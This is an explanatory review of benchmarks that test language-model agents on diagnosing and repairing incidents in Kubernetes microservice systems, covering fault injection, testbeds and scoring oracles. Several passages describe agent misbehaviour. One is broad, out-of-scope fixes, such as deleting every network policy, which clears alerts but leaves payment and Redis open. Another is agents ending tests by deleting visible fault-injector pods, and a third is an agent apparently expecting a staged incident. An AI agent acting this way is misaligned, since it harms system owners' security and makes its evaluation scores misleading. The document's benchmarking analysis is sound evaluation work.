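# Benchmarking language model agents on incident diagnosis and remediation

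## What does incident response ask of an agent?

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping an online service available and healthy. Engineers take turns on call to respond to incidents, which are periods when the service fails or degrades. They have to find out what went wrong, often among dozens or hundreds of interacting programs, and then change the system while customers are still using it. Software companies now give part of this work to agents, which are language models with tools for reading data and running commands. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) mentions products from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Google has built its own agents and that one of them has run on thousands of incidents.

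Researchers test these agents with benchmarks, which are collections of staged incidents and a procedure for judging the response. Most attention goes to whether the agent found the cause and whether the service recovered. But an agent that can change a system can also damage it, so the central question about these benchmarks is whether they also record harm the agent does while fixing the system.

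### A shop built from small programs

Developers usually split large online services into microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. *NetArena* (2025), a benchmark for agents that manage networks, describes a typical web shop. Customers reach a frontend, which calls separate programs for the product catalogue, recommendations, advertisements, the cart, checkout, shipping, currency conversion, payment and email. Checkout also calls payment, shipping, email and currency conversion, and the cart program keeps its data in a store called Redis. A team can update one program without touching the others, but a failure in one program tends to show up in another. For example, when currency conversion stops responding, the customer sees a broken checkout.

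Kubernetes is open-source software that runs such programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. It places each program in one or more pods, the smallest units it manages. Engineers write configuration files, called manifests, that describe the state they want (which version of a program, how many copies, how much memory). Kubernetes keeps adjusting the cluster to match, for instance by starting a new pod when an old one crashes. Related pods usually share a namespace, a named compartment of the cluster. Engineers inspect or change any of this by typing commands into a tool called kubectl.

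An engineer can create a network policy in a cluster to restrict which connections are allowed. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes the rules, which are slightly counterintuitive. By default, a pod accepts connections from anywhere and can open connections to anywhere. Once any policy applies to the pod's incoming or outgoing traffic, only connections that some policy allows can get through in that direction. Kubernetes adds the allowances together, so no policy can forbid a connection that another policy allows. A policy that selects the frontend and allows nothing will therefore cut it off from the other programs, as long as no other policy allows the frontend any connections.

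### What the engineers can see

A running system emits three main kinds of telemetry. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as requests per second, the share of requests that fail, or memory in use. They are useful for finding out when a problem began and how bad it is, but are seldom enough to find the cause. Logs are lines of text that a program writes about individual events, and occasionally one contains an explicit description of the defect. A trace records the path of a single request from program to program and the time spent in each, so it can show where requests stall.

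*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's SRE handbook, adds the system's current state, including its configuration, to this list. Network policies are part of that configuration. The Kubernetes interface for them cannot log the connections they block, so a blocked program typically records only a timeout, and someone has to read the policies to find the reason.

### From the alert to the repair

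For example, in a public task from Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a network policy has blocked a shop's frontend, and the agent has to work out that the policy is the cause. Artificial Analysis is a company that evaluates AI models, and the benchmark adapts an earlier one from IBM.

An incident normally starts with an alert, which monitoring software raises when some measurement crosses a threshold. In *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues at Google advise basing alerts on the symptoms customers experience, not on causes, because alerts on a system's internal behaviour correspond poorly to harm to users. An alert therefore gives the responder little information about the cause. In the example, the alerts show when the incident occurred, and the customer-facing failures lie along the frontend's path. A crashed program, a bad software release, a full disk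 or a network problem could each explain this.

The next step is triage, in which the responder judges how serious the incident is and decides what to do before understanding what went wrong. For a shop, an outage that keeps every customer out is about as serious as an incident gets. Google's handbook warns new engineers to resist the instinct to look for the cause straight away in a major outage. "Stopping the bleeding should be your first priority", it advises, and it suggests diverting traffic to a healthy cluster, dropping some traffic, or switching off parts of the service, while saving logs and other evidence for later.

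Diagnosing an incident means identifying which component and which fault caused it. A fault is the underlying defect, such as a wrong setting, a code bug or a failing disk, as opposed to the failure that users notice. Engineers diagnose incidents by forming hypotheses and trying to eliminate them. In the ITBench-AA task, a successful agent used traces and logs to narrow the problem to traffic at the frontend, then checked a map of the shop's dependencies to see which programs were affected. It then searched the Kubernetes manifests and found the network policy responsible. The correct answer is `otel-demo/NetworkPolicy/frontend-block-all-ports`, which gives the object's namespace, type and name.

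With the frontend cut off, checkout and the cart would receive almost no requests, and an agent could mistake this drop for a fault in those services. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigate for a long time tend to include such symptoms in their answer. These models also tend to name the software that the benchmark's designers used to break the system, which is part of the causal chain in the test but not a cause that an engineer could use. Both errors lower the score. The leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 56.2% over all tasks in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

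Remediation is any action that changes the running system to end the incident. Mitigation is remediation that ends the effect on users, whether or not the fault is gone. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, shows why the distinction matters by comparing two timelines of the same outage. Customers stop suffering near the start if engineers mitigate first and investigate afterwards, but if engineers wait for the perfect fix, customers suffer until someone has found and applied it. Mace recommends that every service have a few mitigations that work without a full understanding of the problem, such as returning to an earlier version of the software, adding capacity, or moving traffic elsewhere. Even these require a rough idea of the type of failure. In the example, restarting or rolling back the frontend would do nothing, because the new pods would carry the same labels as the old ones and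 the policy would still apply to them.

The permanent repair removes whatever allowed the fault to occur. If a deployment script created the blocking policy, for example, deleting the policy from the cluster would end the incident only until the script ran again, so the permanent repair would be to change the script. At Google, a written review of the incident follows, and Crume and colleagues describe how tasks from the review enter the team's ordinary queue of work.

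Someone must also check that the service has recovered, after the mitigation and again after the repair. Kubernetes accepts a new network policy immediately, but a separate network plug-in enforces it, and the Kubernetes API doesn't show exactly when enforcement begins. The plug-in also determines whether a changed policy affects connections that are already open. The reliable check is therefore to send requests through the shop and watch whether they succeed for a while.

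### How a model carries out the steps

A language model on its own produces text. To respond to an incident it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. The harness passes the alert to the model, the model replies with a command, the harness runs the command and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model declares that it has finished. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *ITBench*, the IBM benchmark behind ITBench-AA, write this loop down formally. Let sₜ be the complete state of the system at step t, oₜ what the agent observes and aₜ what it does. Then

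- sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁): the new state depends on the old state and the agent's last action;
- oₜ = h(sₜ): the agent observes some function of the state, in general not the whole of it;
- aₜ = f(oₜ, given all earlier observations and actions): the agent chooses its next action from what it has seen and done so far.

The second line matters most for assessing harm, because an action can change a part of the state that the agent never observes afterwards.

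The observations also have to be small enough for a model to process. The logs, traces and metrics from one incident would not fit in the context window of early 2025 models, so Jha and colleagues gave their agent tools that extract and summarise this data. Another of their tools translates plain language into commands, so a request to list all pods in the default namespace becomes `kubectl get pods -n default`. Clark and colleagues provide more direct tools in SREGym, a benchmark in which agents work on a running system. Their agents can query metrics, search logs, inspect traces and run kubectl commands. They can also submit a diagnosis and, later, report that the mitigation is complete.

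Querying telemetry does not change the system, but some kubectl commands do. `kubectl get` and `kubectl logs` only read, while `kubectl patch` edits an object's settings, `kubectl delete` removes the object, and `kubectl rollout restart` replaces a program's pods. In SREGym, read-only kubectl commands made up 60–72% of all tool calls, and agents ran about 19 to 28 of them before first attempting mitigation. Stratus, an agent built for SRE, favoured patching settings, which made up about 40% of its changes, whereas the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex favoured restarts.

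Some commands both investigate a system and change it. About a fifth of the Codex commands that changed the system were `kubectl run`, which Codex used to start temporary containers and test the network from inside the cluster. This is a sensible way to diagnose a blocked connection, but it adds containers that somebody should remove afterwards. Google's handbook warns that human engineers' active tests can alter the results of later tests, and it recommends keeping notes of every change so that engineers can restore the earlier configuration.

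Companies can limit an agent to gathering information. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a Google system called AI Alert that collects evidence about a new alert within roughly two minutes but cannot change anything. A second system, AI Operator, investigates and then selects a mitigation. A human must approve the mitigation for critical operations, but in minor incidents AI Operator can proceed alone, subject to automatic safety checks. It then waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared.

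### Two ways to unblock the frontend

ITBench-AA tests only diagnosis. Its agents receive a snapshot of the broken shop that they can read but not change, so they cannot repair the frontend. The two fixes below are invented examples of what an agent might do about the same incident on a running system. In these examples, the shop also has network policies covering other pods. One lets only the cart program reach the Redis store, and another lets only the frontend and checkout reach payment.

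The narrow fix is to delete only `frontend-block-all-ports`. No policy then applies to the frontend, its connections return to the default, and customers can shop again. If the blocking policy had been a deliberate baseline, the better narrow fix would be to keep it and add a policy allowing the traffic the frontend needs. In iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise for engineers, the learner keeps a policy that denies all incoming traffic and writes a second one that lets frontend pods reach an orders program on a single port.

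The broad fix is to delete every network policy in the namespace. This takes one command, requires no knowledge of which policy was at fault, and lets customers shop again just as quickly. But it also lets any pod in the cluster open a connection to the Redis store and to payment. *Inside Job* (2025), a study of network misconfigurations in Kubernetes, calls the allow-everything default "clearly too permissive" because an attacker who has taken over one program can easily move on to others. An agent could produce much the same exposure without deleting anything. Kubernetes' documentation includes a short policy that allows all incoming connections to all pods in a namespace. Once that policy is applied, no other policy can block incoming connections to those pods, although the old policies would still be listed.

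None of this would trouble a customer or set off an alert about failed requests. Jha and colleagues define the goal of an SRE scenario as clearing the alerts that began it, and both the broad fix and the narrow one do that. The loss of protection is a side effect, meaning a change that the agent's actions caused but the remediation did not require. Removing the Redis store's policy is also an out-of-scope action, since the incident never affected that store.

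An agent's response to an incident can be judged by whether it found the cause, whether the service recovered, and what else changed. These outcomes can occur in almost any combination, as a few possible responses to the blocked frontend show.

| The agent's response | Cause found? | Service recovered? | What else changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the blocking policy and deletes only that | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
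| Names the blocking policy and deletes all policies | Yes | Yes | Other programs lose their protection |
| Names a bug in the frontend and restarts it | No | No | New frontend pods, still blocked |
| Names a bug in the frontend, then deletes all policies in case the network is involved | No | Yes | Other programs lose their protection |

A test of diagnosis alone cannot distinguish the first two responses, and a test of whether customers can shop again fails only the restart. Clark and colleagues judge diagnosis and mitigation separately and also count the runs in which both succeed, which they call end-to-end success. Even so, an agent could name the right policy and restore the shop while leaving payment open to every pod.

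Broad action is sometimes justified. Google's advice for a major outage includes switching off whole subsystems, and an engineer who is losing sales by the minute and cannot find the faulty policy might reasonably delete them all, write down what they were, and restore the others within the hour. The agent in the second row already knew which policy to delete, so it had no such justification. Broad actions are more worrying when nobody knows that anything was lost. Mace observes that engineers cannot know the knock-on effects of a mitigation until they have used it for real. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give an example from routine work, where returning to the last good version after dozens of changes may also remove security patches.

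To detect a loss of this kind, a benchmark must specify what state the system should be in, beyond being free of errors. This is easy to do for network policies. NetArena gives its agents the list of programs that should be able to reach each other and reports every mismatch between that list and the actual connections. If the list is complete, a Redis store open to the whole cluster counts as a mismatch, just as an unreachable frontend does.

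## How are realistic incidents created for a test?

*SRE-Marathon* (2026) groups existing benchmarks into three designs. Some give the agent saved telemetry. Others save the state of a broken system and let the agent query it through tools. The rest run a live testbed, which the agent can inspect and change. The choice of design limits what harm researchers can record, because an agent can only damage a system that it can change. *SRE-Marathon*'s own benchmark includes defects that arrive through the software build pipeline.

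*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with Train Ticket, a test application that imitates a railway booking site. In the example, one of its databases has become read-only, and users report that payments fail. With saved telemetry, a model receives a fixed set of logs and measurements and searches it for rejected writes. With a saved system state, the agent starts with only the complaint. It has to look up which programs the payment service depends on, pick out the order service, and request that service's logs. On a live testbed, it could take the same steps and then make the database writable again.

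Cloud-OpsBench uses saved states of a real Kubernetes cluster. Wang and colleagues break the cluster, confirm that the fault has taken effect, and save the cluster's configuration, the condition of its components and a map of their dependencies, along with the logs, events and metrics from the incident. When an agent later requests a list of pods, it receives the list recorded from the real cluster. ITBench-AA falls between saved telemetry and a saved state, since its agents use shell commands to search the files of a recorded incident, and those files include the Kubernetes manifests.

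In ITBench's formal loop, the agent's actions help determine the system's next state. In a recorded benchmark, the state stays the same whatever the agent does (sₜ = s₀ at every step).

### Two early live testbeds

*AIOpsLab* (2025), which Chen, Shetty and colleagues presented at the MLSys conference, has most of the parts that later live benchmarks share. It runs a hotel booking site and a social network from DeathStarBench, a public collection of microservice programs. A load generator called wrk2 sends them a steady stream of requests, because without traffic a fault would affect no requests and leave little telemetry.

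The researchers then break the application with Chaos Mesh, an open-source tool for deliberately disrupting Kubernetes clusters, and with their own fault library. They distinguish symptomatic faults, such as a crashed pod or lost network packets, from functional faults, such as a wrong setting, which have an underlying defect to find and repair. A program called the orchestrator connects the agent to the cluster. It describes the problem, offers a set of permitted actions, carries out the action the agent chooses and returns the result. The paper has 48 problems, and the pool had grown to 100 by the time of the conference talk. In each problem, the agent must do one of four tasks: detect that something is wrong, locate it, analyse the cause, or mitigate it.

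To build ITBench, Jha and colleagues examined 105 real incidents from IBM's own software products. In one, staff shrinking a search database to save money accidentally removed healthy machines. Parts of the data became unavailable, seven services raised alerts for high error rates, and the incident lasted three hours. Jha and colleagues outline three ways to recreate it: change the database's port or address, delete one of its machines along with the attached storage, or make part of the data read-only. They left some other incident patterns out of the benchmark because they could not reproduce them accurately enough.

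The published version has 102 scenarios, 42 about SRE and the rest about compliance or cloud costs. The SRE scenarios come from 21 patterns, each staged once with traces and once without, because only about a fifth of real applications have tracing switched on. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did much worse without traces, mitigating 2.9% of those scenarios compared with 11.4% of all the SRE scenarios.

The main application is Astronomy Shop, the demonstration shop in the blocked-frontend example. It comes with its own load generator. Jha and colleagues inject faults with Ansible playbooks, scripts that carry out administrative steps. One playbook creates a network policy meant to block a chosen port on a chosen program, and a matching step removes the policy afterwards. Anyone can make a new scenario by naming a different program. Before the agent starts, the benchmark software checks that the application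 was running properly and that the fault has set off the expected alerts.

Jha and colleagues also calculate how hard each scenario is:

complexity = ∛(length of the fault's path × steps needed to resolve it × technologies involved)

The path is the chain of components through which the fault spreads. In the hardest pattern listed, a corrupt deployment spreads through eight components, takes six steps to resolve and involves three programming technologies, so its score is ∛(8 × 6 × 3), or about 5.2. A simple pod failure involves one component, one step and two technologies, so it scores about 1.3. The formula ignores how much damage a careless repair could do, so a one-step incident on a payment database would count as easy.

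### What SREGym changed

Clark and colleagues ported 34 of SREGym's 90 problems from these two benchmarks, wrote 43 more that involve similar failures in other applications or components, and added 13 of kinds that neither had. They criticize both benchmarks, which some of them helped create. Clark and two co-authors had worked on ITBench, and one of the two, Yinfang Chen, is the first author of AIOpsLab.

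Clark and colleagues define a problem in SREGym as P = (E, I, F, O). E is the system environment, I the interface through which the agent observes and changes it, F the set of faults and disturbances, and O a pair of oracles, one for the diagnosis and one for the mitigation. Because the parts are separate, a developer can put the same fault into another application or add a second fault without rewriting the rest. SREGym has 47 basic faults and 139 places to put them. Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable combinations, after excluding pairs that make no sense, such as a database fault in a program without a database. SREGym's 90 problems use about 2.5% of these combinations.

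SREGym's interface is also less restrictive than AIOpsLab's. AIOpsLab routes every action through an orchestrator designed for agents that alternate between written reasoning and single actions, so developers have to adapt other kinds of agents to it. SREGym offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, and requires only that agents submit their answers. Clark and colleagues could therefore test Claude Code and Codex much as programmers use them. They also have each agent handle the whole incident, reasoning that evidence gathered during diagnosis shapes the repair.

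| | AIOpsLab | ITBench (SRE part) | SREGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Hotel booking site, social network | Astronomy Shop, with others in its library | All of these, Train Ticket, a flight booking service and a satellite simulator |
| User traffic | wrk2 | The shop's load generator | A workload for each application |
| Fault injection | Chaos Mesh and its own library | Ansible playbooks, some using Chaos Mesh | Python injectors for faults from application settings down to disks |
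| Agent interface | Orchestrator with set actions | Tools that turn plain language into queries and commands | Standard tool servers, including kubectl |
| SRE problems | 48, later 100 | 42 | 90 |

All three applications are much smaller than the systems they imitate. Train Ticket, the largest application in SREGym, has 40 microservices, while companies such as Uber and Netflix run thousands. An agent in the test therefore has fewer possible sources of a fault to consider, and a bad repair can disrupt fewer other services.

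### A retry storm, step by step

Metastable failures continue after the event that triggered them has ended. SREGym stages one in the hotel booking application as follows.

1. The injector changes how the programs call one another. A caller now waits only 50 milliseconds for a connection and, if it gets none, tries again up to 30 times. While the system is fast, these settings do no visible harm.
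2. The load generator raises traffic to 3,000 requests a second. The application copes, but with little capacity to spare.
3. A brief burst of artificial work occupies the processors. The programs slow down, calls begin to exceed 50 milliseconds, and the callers all retry at once.
4. The burst ends, but the retries continue. If every request made one such call and used all its retries, each second's requests would produce 90,000 further calls. The programs fall behind on this traffic, so new requests time out as well and add retries of their own.

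When an agent starts investigating, the burst that started the trouble is over and no program has crashed. The agent can see slow calls in the traces and the retry settings in the configuration. Clark and colleagues also pair each metastable problem with an infrastructure limit, such as a cap on processor time or memory. The limit produces no error message, so an agent discovers it only by reading the deployment's configuration.

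The overload sustains itself even after the retry settings are corrected, so the intended remedy also includes lifting the cap and restarting the application to clear the backlog. Restarting is part of the right answer here, although it does nothing for a frontend blocked by a network policy. In the tests, agents almost never discovered the cap, but some restored the service by correcting the settings and restarting the affected programs. This repair leaves the cap in place, so the system may run just as short of capacity when traffic next surges.

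Staging this failure requires careful timing. Traffic must already be high when the burst begins, and the mitigation oracle must keep checking the system afterwards, because an apparent recovery may only be a pause before a relapse. Clark and colleagues argue that Ansible playbooks are poorly suited to this because the coordination ends up in improvised shell scripts, whereas SREGym schedules the faults and checks in one Python program.

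SREGym also stages incidents with several independent faults. In one, a scheduling error keeps a monitoring program from starting while a wrong port number breaks the social network's user service. Only the port error affects customers, so the agent should deal with it first. ITBench already put several faults into some scenarios to produce a flood of alerts, so the newer feature of SREGym is control over when each event happens.

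### Noise

Real clusters always have minor disturbances unrelated to the incident, such as pods that crash and restart or a few requests that fail. Clark and colleagues call brief disturbances that correct themselves noise, and they add it to tests deliberately. During a noisy run, the software picks two disturbances at random every five minutes and lets each last two minutes. The agent has to distinguish their effects from those of the real fault.

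Noise lowered diagnosis scores for every combination of agent and model. Claude Code fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, Codex from 70.0% to 59.3%, and Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.5% to 51.5%. Stratus with the weaker model Kimi K2.5 started at 40.4% and lost only about two points. Clark and colleagues conclude that noise affects mitigation less, and mitigation scores hardly changed for three of the four combinations. But the mitigation score of Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 78.5% to 61.1%, the largest fall in either measure, and they found that it often ran out of time in noisy runs.

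The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, whether or not it was injected noise. In one problem, the frontend lacked a required setting, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, a permanent feature of the application, and Claude Code blamed the tracing software. An agent that blames a memory limit will typically raise it, which changes a component unrelated to the incident. Noise therefore creates more chances to observe out-of-scope actions, if someone checks for them.

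The simulated noise is still simpler than real noise. It leaves out erratic traffic, partial network failures and resources that run out over days.

### Faults in the operating system and hardware

Most problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench involve the application or its Kubernetes settings. SREGym also includes faults at lower levels of the system. One injector uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel, to make operating system functions fail. Another uses a kernel module to simulate bad disk sectors.

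In the disk problem, reading a file sometimes returns an error. The databases on that machine crash with an input/output error because they cannot read their files. Clark and colleagues ran Stratus, Claude Code and Codex three times each without noise, and no agent identified the mechanism in any run. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy user traffic or poor error handling in the application. None suggested reading the kernel's log or the drive's health record, which Clark and colleagues consider the standard response.

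This is good evidence that the agents did not consider hardware, but weaker evidence about how they would handle a failing disk in production. A simulated bad sector may not appear in the drive's health record, because the drive is healthy. Harm is also more likely with this kind of fault, because an agent that mistakes a disk error for an application bug may restart or rebuild a database whose files are already at risk.

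### Defects or symptoms?

Tools such as Chaos Mesh kill pods, drop packets or slow down processors. Clark and colleagues object that these tools produce symptoms without an underlying fault. If Chaos Mesh is dropping a shop's packets, no change to the shop will fix the problem, and the only "mitigation" is to stop Chaos Mesh. They recommend injecting defects, such as a wrong port number, a missing setting or faulty code, so that the agent has something to repair.

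By their count, 6 of 36 SRE scenarios in ITBench rely on a Chaos Mesh schedule. MicroRemed, a 2025 benchmark for repairing microservices, takes all its faults from Chaos Mesh. The objection is therefore serious for MicroRemed, which is meant to test repairs, and fairly mild for ITBench, where it doesn't apply to most scenarios. Cloud-OpsBench also uses a tool of this kind, but its agents only diagnose faults, and finding the component that is losing packets is a reasonable exercise even if nobody could repair it.

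This distinction is not always clear. SREGym itself kills pods and overloads processors, often as noise. In the retry storm, the processor burst is a symptom in this sense, but it soon ends, and the agent can correct the bad settings that remain. The disk problem is harder to classify. An agent cannot repair a bad sector, real or simulated, with kubectl, and the sensible response would be to move the database to another disk.

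Injection tools can also reveal that an incident is a test. In AIOpsLab and ITBench they run as recognisable pods, which an agent can find and switch off. An agent that learned to end incidents by deleting unfamiliar pods would do well in such a test but could do great damage in a real cluster. SREGym hides its injectors behind a proxy. Even so, in one run an agent blamed a slow service on a rule adding about 150 milliseconds of delay in each direction through netem, Linux's tool for imitating a slow network. No such rule existed, and the actual fault was a memory-management setting. The guess is consistent with an agent that expects staged incidents, though a single run is weak evidence.

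### Live or recorded?

Clark and colleagues argue that a benchmark should use live systems because troubleshooting means forming a hypothesis, testing it and watching what happens. In their view, a snapshot reduces this to sorting through logs. That is a fair description of saved telemetry, but it fits Cloud-OpsBench less well, because its agents choose what to inspect and receive only what they ask for. Still, an agent cannot run experiments on any recording, such as starting a temporary container to test a connection or changing a setting to see whether errors fall, because the recording contains only what was collected from the original cluster.

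An agent also cannot make a recorded system worse. On a live testbed, a wrong command affects the rest of the run, and the agent has to work with whatever it has broken. In a conference talk on ITBench, Jha and colleagues warned that actions that change a system can be hazardous, and listed database deletions among the disasters to prevent. They run their agents in containers and describe the test cluster as a sort of "playground", where destructive mistakes are acceptable because the software removes the environment afterwards. Researchers can measure the damage before then. Wang and colleagues' benchmark excludes live remediation, so it cannot provide evidence about this kind of harm.

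The argument for recordings is that they make tests fairer and cheaper. The same injected fault can differ in severity, duration and reach between live runs, depending on traffic, where Kubernetes has placed the pods, and which retries are under way. Two agents tested in separate runs may therefore face different incidents, and part of the gap between their scores may be due to luck. A recording gives both agents the same evidence and the same question.

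An agent's results can vary between runs of the same live test. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on each ITBench scenario, and it diagnosed one scenario in six runs, another in one run, and a third scenario in eight. They attribute this to small changes in live telemetry that alter the text the model produces. A recording removes only the variation that comes from the system, because a model's output can vary even when its input does not. This is presumably why Artificial Analysis and IBM repeat every ITBench-AA task three times on an unchanged snapshot.

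Differences in fault severity also tend to average out over repeated live runs, provided that severity does not depend on which agent is being tested. The runs then give a fair, though noisier, estimate of each agent's average. Wang and colleagues accept that repetition can estimate the average and the spread, but object that it cannot guarantee identical observations. This matters most when comparing how two agents investigated a particular incident. Three runs per problem, as in SREGym, are too few to show much about how two agents compare on a single problem, but a ten-point gap over all 90 problems is harder to attribute to chance.

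Repeating live runs takes a lot of time, however. For each run, the software has to build a clean system, start the traffic, inject the fault, confirm that it has taken effect, wait for the agent and clean up. SREGym's published results cover 2,160 live runs: 90 problems, four combinations of agent and model, two noise conditions and three runs of each. At the average mitigation times that Clark and colleagues report, the agents' work alone would take roughly 490 hours, although separate clusters can run in parallel. Wang and colleagues stage each of their 754 cases once and can then replay it to any number of agents.

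Live and recorded tests can share incidents. ITBench-AA adapts ITBench's dataset into 59 recorded tasks, and Clark and colleagues note that SREGym could generate recorded datasets too. A developer could compare many agents cheaply on recordings and then test the best ones live, where their repairs can fail or do damage.

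## How is a diagnosis or a remediation judged correct?

Researchers who inject a fault know what is wrong with the system, so they have an answer key. They still need an oracle, a procedure for comparing the agent's work with the key and deciding whether it is correct. This is difficult because engineers can describe one cause in many ways and end one incident by several routes. The oracle has to accept good answers that are worded differently from the key without also accepting answers that would send an engineer to the wrong program.

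### Matching a label

The simplest oracle compares the agent's answer with a stored label. When *AIOpsLab* asks an agent to locate a fault, its code checks for an exact match:

score = 1 if the answer equals the label, otherwise 0

If the agent submits a ranked list, the score can also count whether the correct label comes first (top-1) or among the first three (top-3). When the task is to analyse the cause, the agent has to give two labels, one for the system layer that contains the fault and one for the type of fault.

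Matching answers against labels takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. But Clark and colleagues found that agents often reported the right cause and failed because their wording did not match the label. They attribute this to the labels, which can be ambiguous and can overlap. If a network policy blocks the frontend, for example, one engineer might call it a network fault and another a configuration fault, and both would be right. Matching can also accept answers that were poorly reasoned. *AIOpsLab* describes agents that reached correct answers through wrong reasoning, and some guesses will succeed because there are only a few layers and fault types to choose from.

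Jha and colleagues also use exact matching for ITBench's main diagnosis score. A run succeeds if the root cause that the agent names is exactly the one in the key. Because they repeat each scenario, they report a measure called pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = average over scenarios of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. ITBench uses k = 1, which reduces the formula to c/n. A scenario that an agent solves in six of ten runs therefore contributes 0.6.

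The match checks only whether the agent named the faulty component. Jha and colleagues had no automatic way to grade an agent's description of the fault when they published ITBench. An agent could therefore pass by naming the right component, even if it invented the bug.

### Credit for near misses

Exact matching gives the same zero to an agent that blames the faulty program's neighbour and to one that blames something unrelated. Jha and colleagues therefore added a second measure, Normalized Topology-Aware Match (NTAM). It requires a map of the system, with components as points and their relationships as lines between them. It can be written as

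NTAM = F(closeness, importance, length mismatch), scaled to lie between 0 and 1

- Closeness: a component in the answer earns more the nearer it lies to a true one on the map. The type of connection counts too, and components with few connections earn more, because naming one of them narrows the search further.
- Importance: finding the origin of the fault earns more than finding a component further along its path.
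- Length mismatch: an answer loses points for listing too many components or too few.

Researchers can adjust the weights in each part of F, so two NTAM scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same weights. Researchers can use NTAM to grade either the root cause alone or the whole path along which the fault spread.

GPT-4o matched the root cause exactly in 13.8% of ITBench runs, but its root-cause NTAM averaged 0.39. If its exact matches scored 1, the remaining answers must have averaged about 0.29, so many of them were at least partly in the right area. It is less clear how much this would help an engineer, because in a small shop application where the frontend calls most other programs, a random guess is rarely more than a few steps from the fault.

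Clark and colleagues object that NTAM requires detailed annotations of how each fault spreads, which are laborious to write and easy to get wrong. The problem grows with the benchmark, because every new combination of fault and program has its own path to annotate.

### All the causes and nothing else

ITBench-AA asks for the smallest set of independent root causes, and Artificial Analysis and IBM score it with a rule they call average precision at full recall. Recall is the share of the true causes that the agent found, and precision is the share of its answers that are true causes. If T is the set of true causes and A is the agent's answer, then

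score = 0 if A leaves out any member of T, otherwise |T| / |A|

where the bars mean the number of items in the set. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's second account of the benchmark, the rule appears as "recall-gated precision", because an answer earns nothing until it includes every true cause.

Suppose an incident has two causes. An agent that names only one scores 0, and an agent that names both plus two components that were not causes scores 2/4, or 0.5. Requiring every cause makes sense because an incident with two independent faults may continue after someone repairs the first. The precision term stops an agent from passing by listing every component. If an incident has one cause, an answer that lists it among fifty objects scores only 0.02. But the rule is harsh on partial success, because an engineer would much rather receive one of two true causes than a completely wrong answer, and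 both score 0.

A model's average score doesn't show what share of incidents it diagnosed perfectly. A model would average 50% if half its answers were perfect and the rest scored 0, but also if every answer contained the one true cause and one mistake. The leading model on Artificial Analysis' results page averaged 56.2%. Since a run can score at most 1, and scores 0 if it misses any cause, that model must have found every true cause in at least 56.2% of its runs.

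### A checklist

SREGym lets agents explain the cause in ordinary sentences, which no simple comparison can grade. Clark and colleagues give a language model the agent's diagnosis and a description of the injected fault, and ask it nine yes-or-no questions:

| Dimension | Does the diagnosis... |
|---|---|
| Location | 1. name the component where the fault began? |
| | 2. distinguish that component from others that failed as a consequence? |
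| | 3. avoid presenting a healthy component as the origin? |
| Nature of the fault | 4. identify the mechanism, such as a wrong port or a missing setting? |
| | 5. give concrete details, such as the port number or the setting's name? |
| | 6. avoid blaming an unrelated type of fault? |
| Scope | 7. avoid blaming components that were not involved? |
| | 8. include every component that contributed or was affected? |
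| | 9. describe the impact correctly? |

The model also supplies evidence and a confidence level for each answer, but only the answers enter the score. Each dimension's score sₖ is its share of yes answers, and the total is the average of the three:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3, and the diagnosis passes if S ≥ 7/9

Each dimension has three questions and equal weight, so S is the number of yes answers divided by nine. The threshold is high enough that a diagnosis fails if it misses a whole dimension. For example, an agent that finds the right component and fully describes the scope but gets the mechanism entirely wrong scores (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 6/9, and fails. An agent that reports that the port is wrong but doesn't give the number loses only question 5 and passes with 8/9.

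The questions overlap, so an agent can lose several points for one mistake. An agent that blames a healthy database instead of the faulty program would get a no on at least questions 1, 3 and 7, which is enough to fail. In SREGym's disk problem, no run scored above 0.22, which is two yes answers.

A checklist also helps researchers see where a diagnosis went wrong. In one run on a metastable failure, Codex found the hidden resource limit but dismissed the faulty application setting as a by-product. Clark and colleagues describe this diagnosis as right about location but wrong about scope, a distinction that a single label would not record.

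The judging model compares the agent's answer with the answer key and does not inspect the cluster, so its verdict depends on how complete the key is. If an agent correctly identified a second, accidental defect in a test application, the judge could mark it down for reporting a faulty component that isn't in the key.

### Can a model be trusted to judge?

Clark and colleagues tested their judge on 100 diagnoses from their runs. A human expert labelled each one independently, and three models applied the checklist: Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is SREGym's default judge, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They report how often each pair agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

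κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The published figures imply that pₑ was about 0.5, as expected if about half the diagnoses passed. Sonnet agreed with the expert on 95 of the 100, so its kappa is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.90.

| Agreement (kappa) | Human expert | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 95% (0.90) | | |
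| GPT-5.4 | 85% (0.70) | 88% (0.76) | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88% (0.76) | 91% (0.82) | 97% (0.94) |

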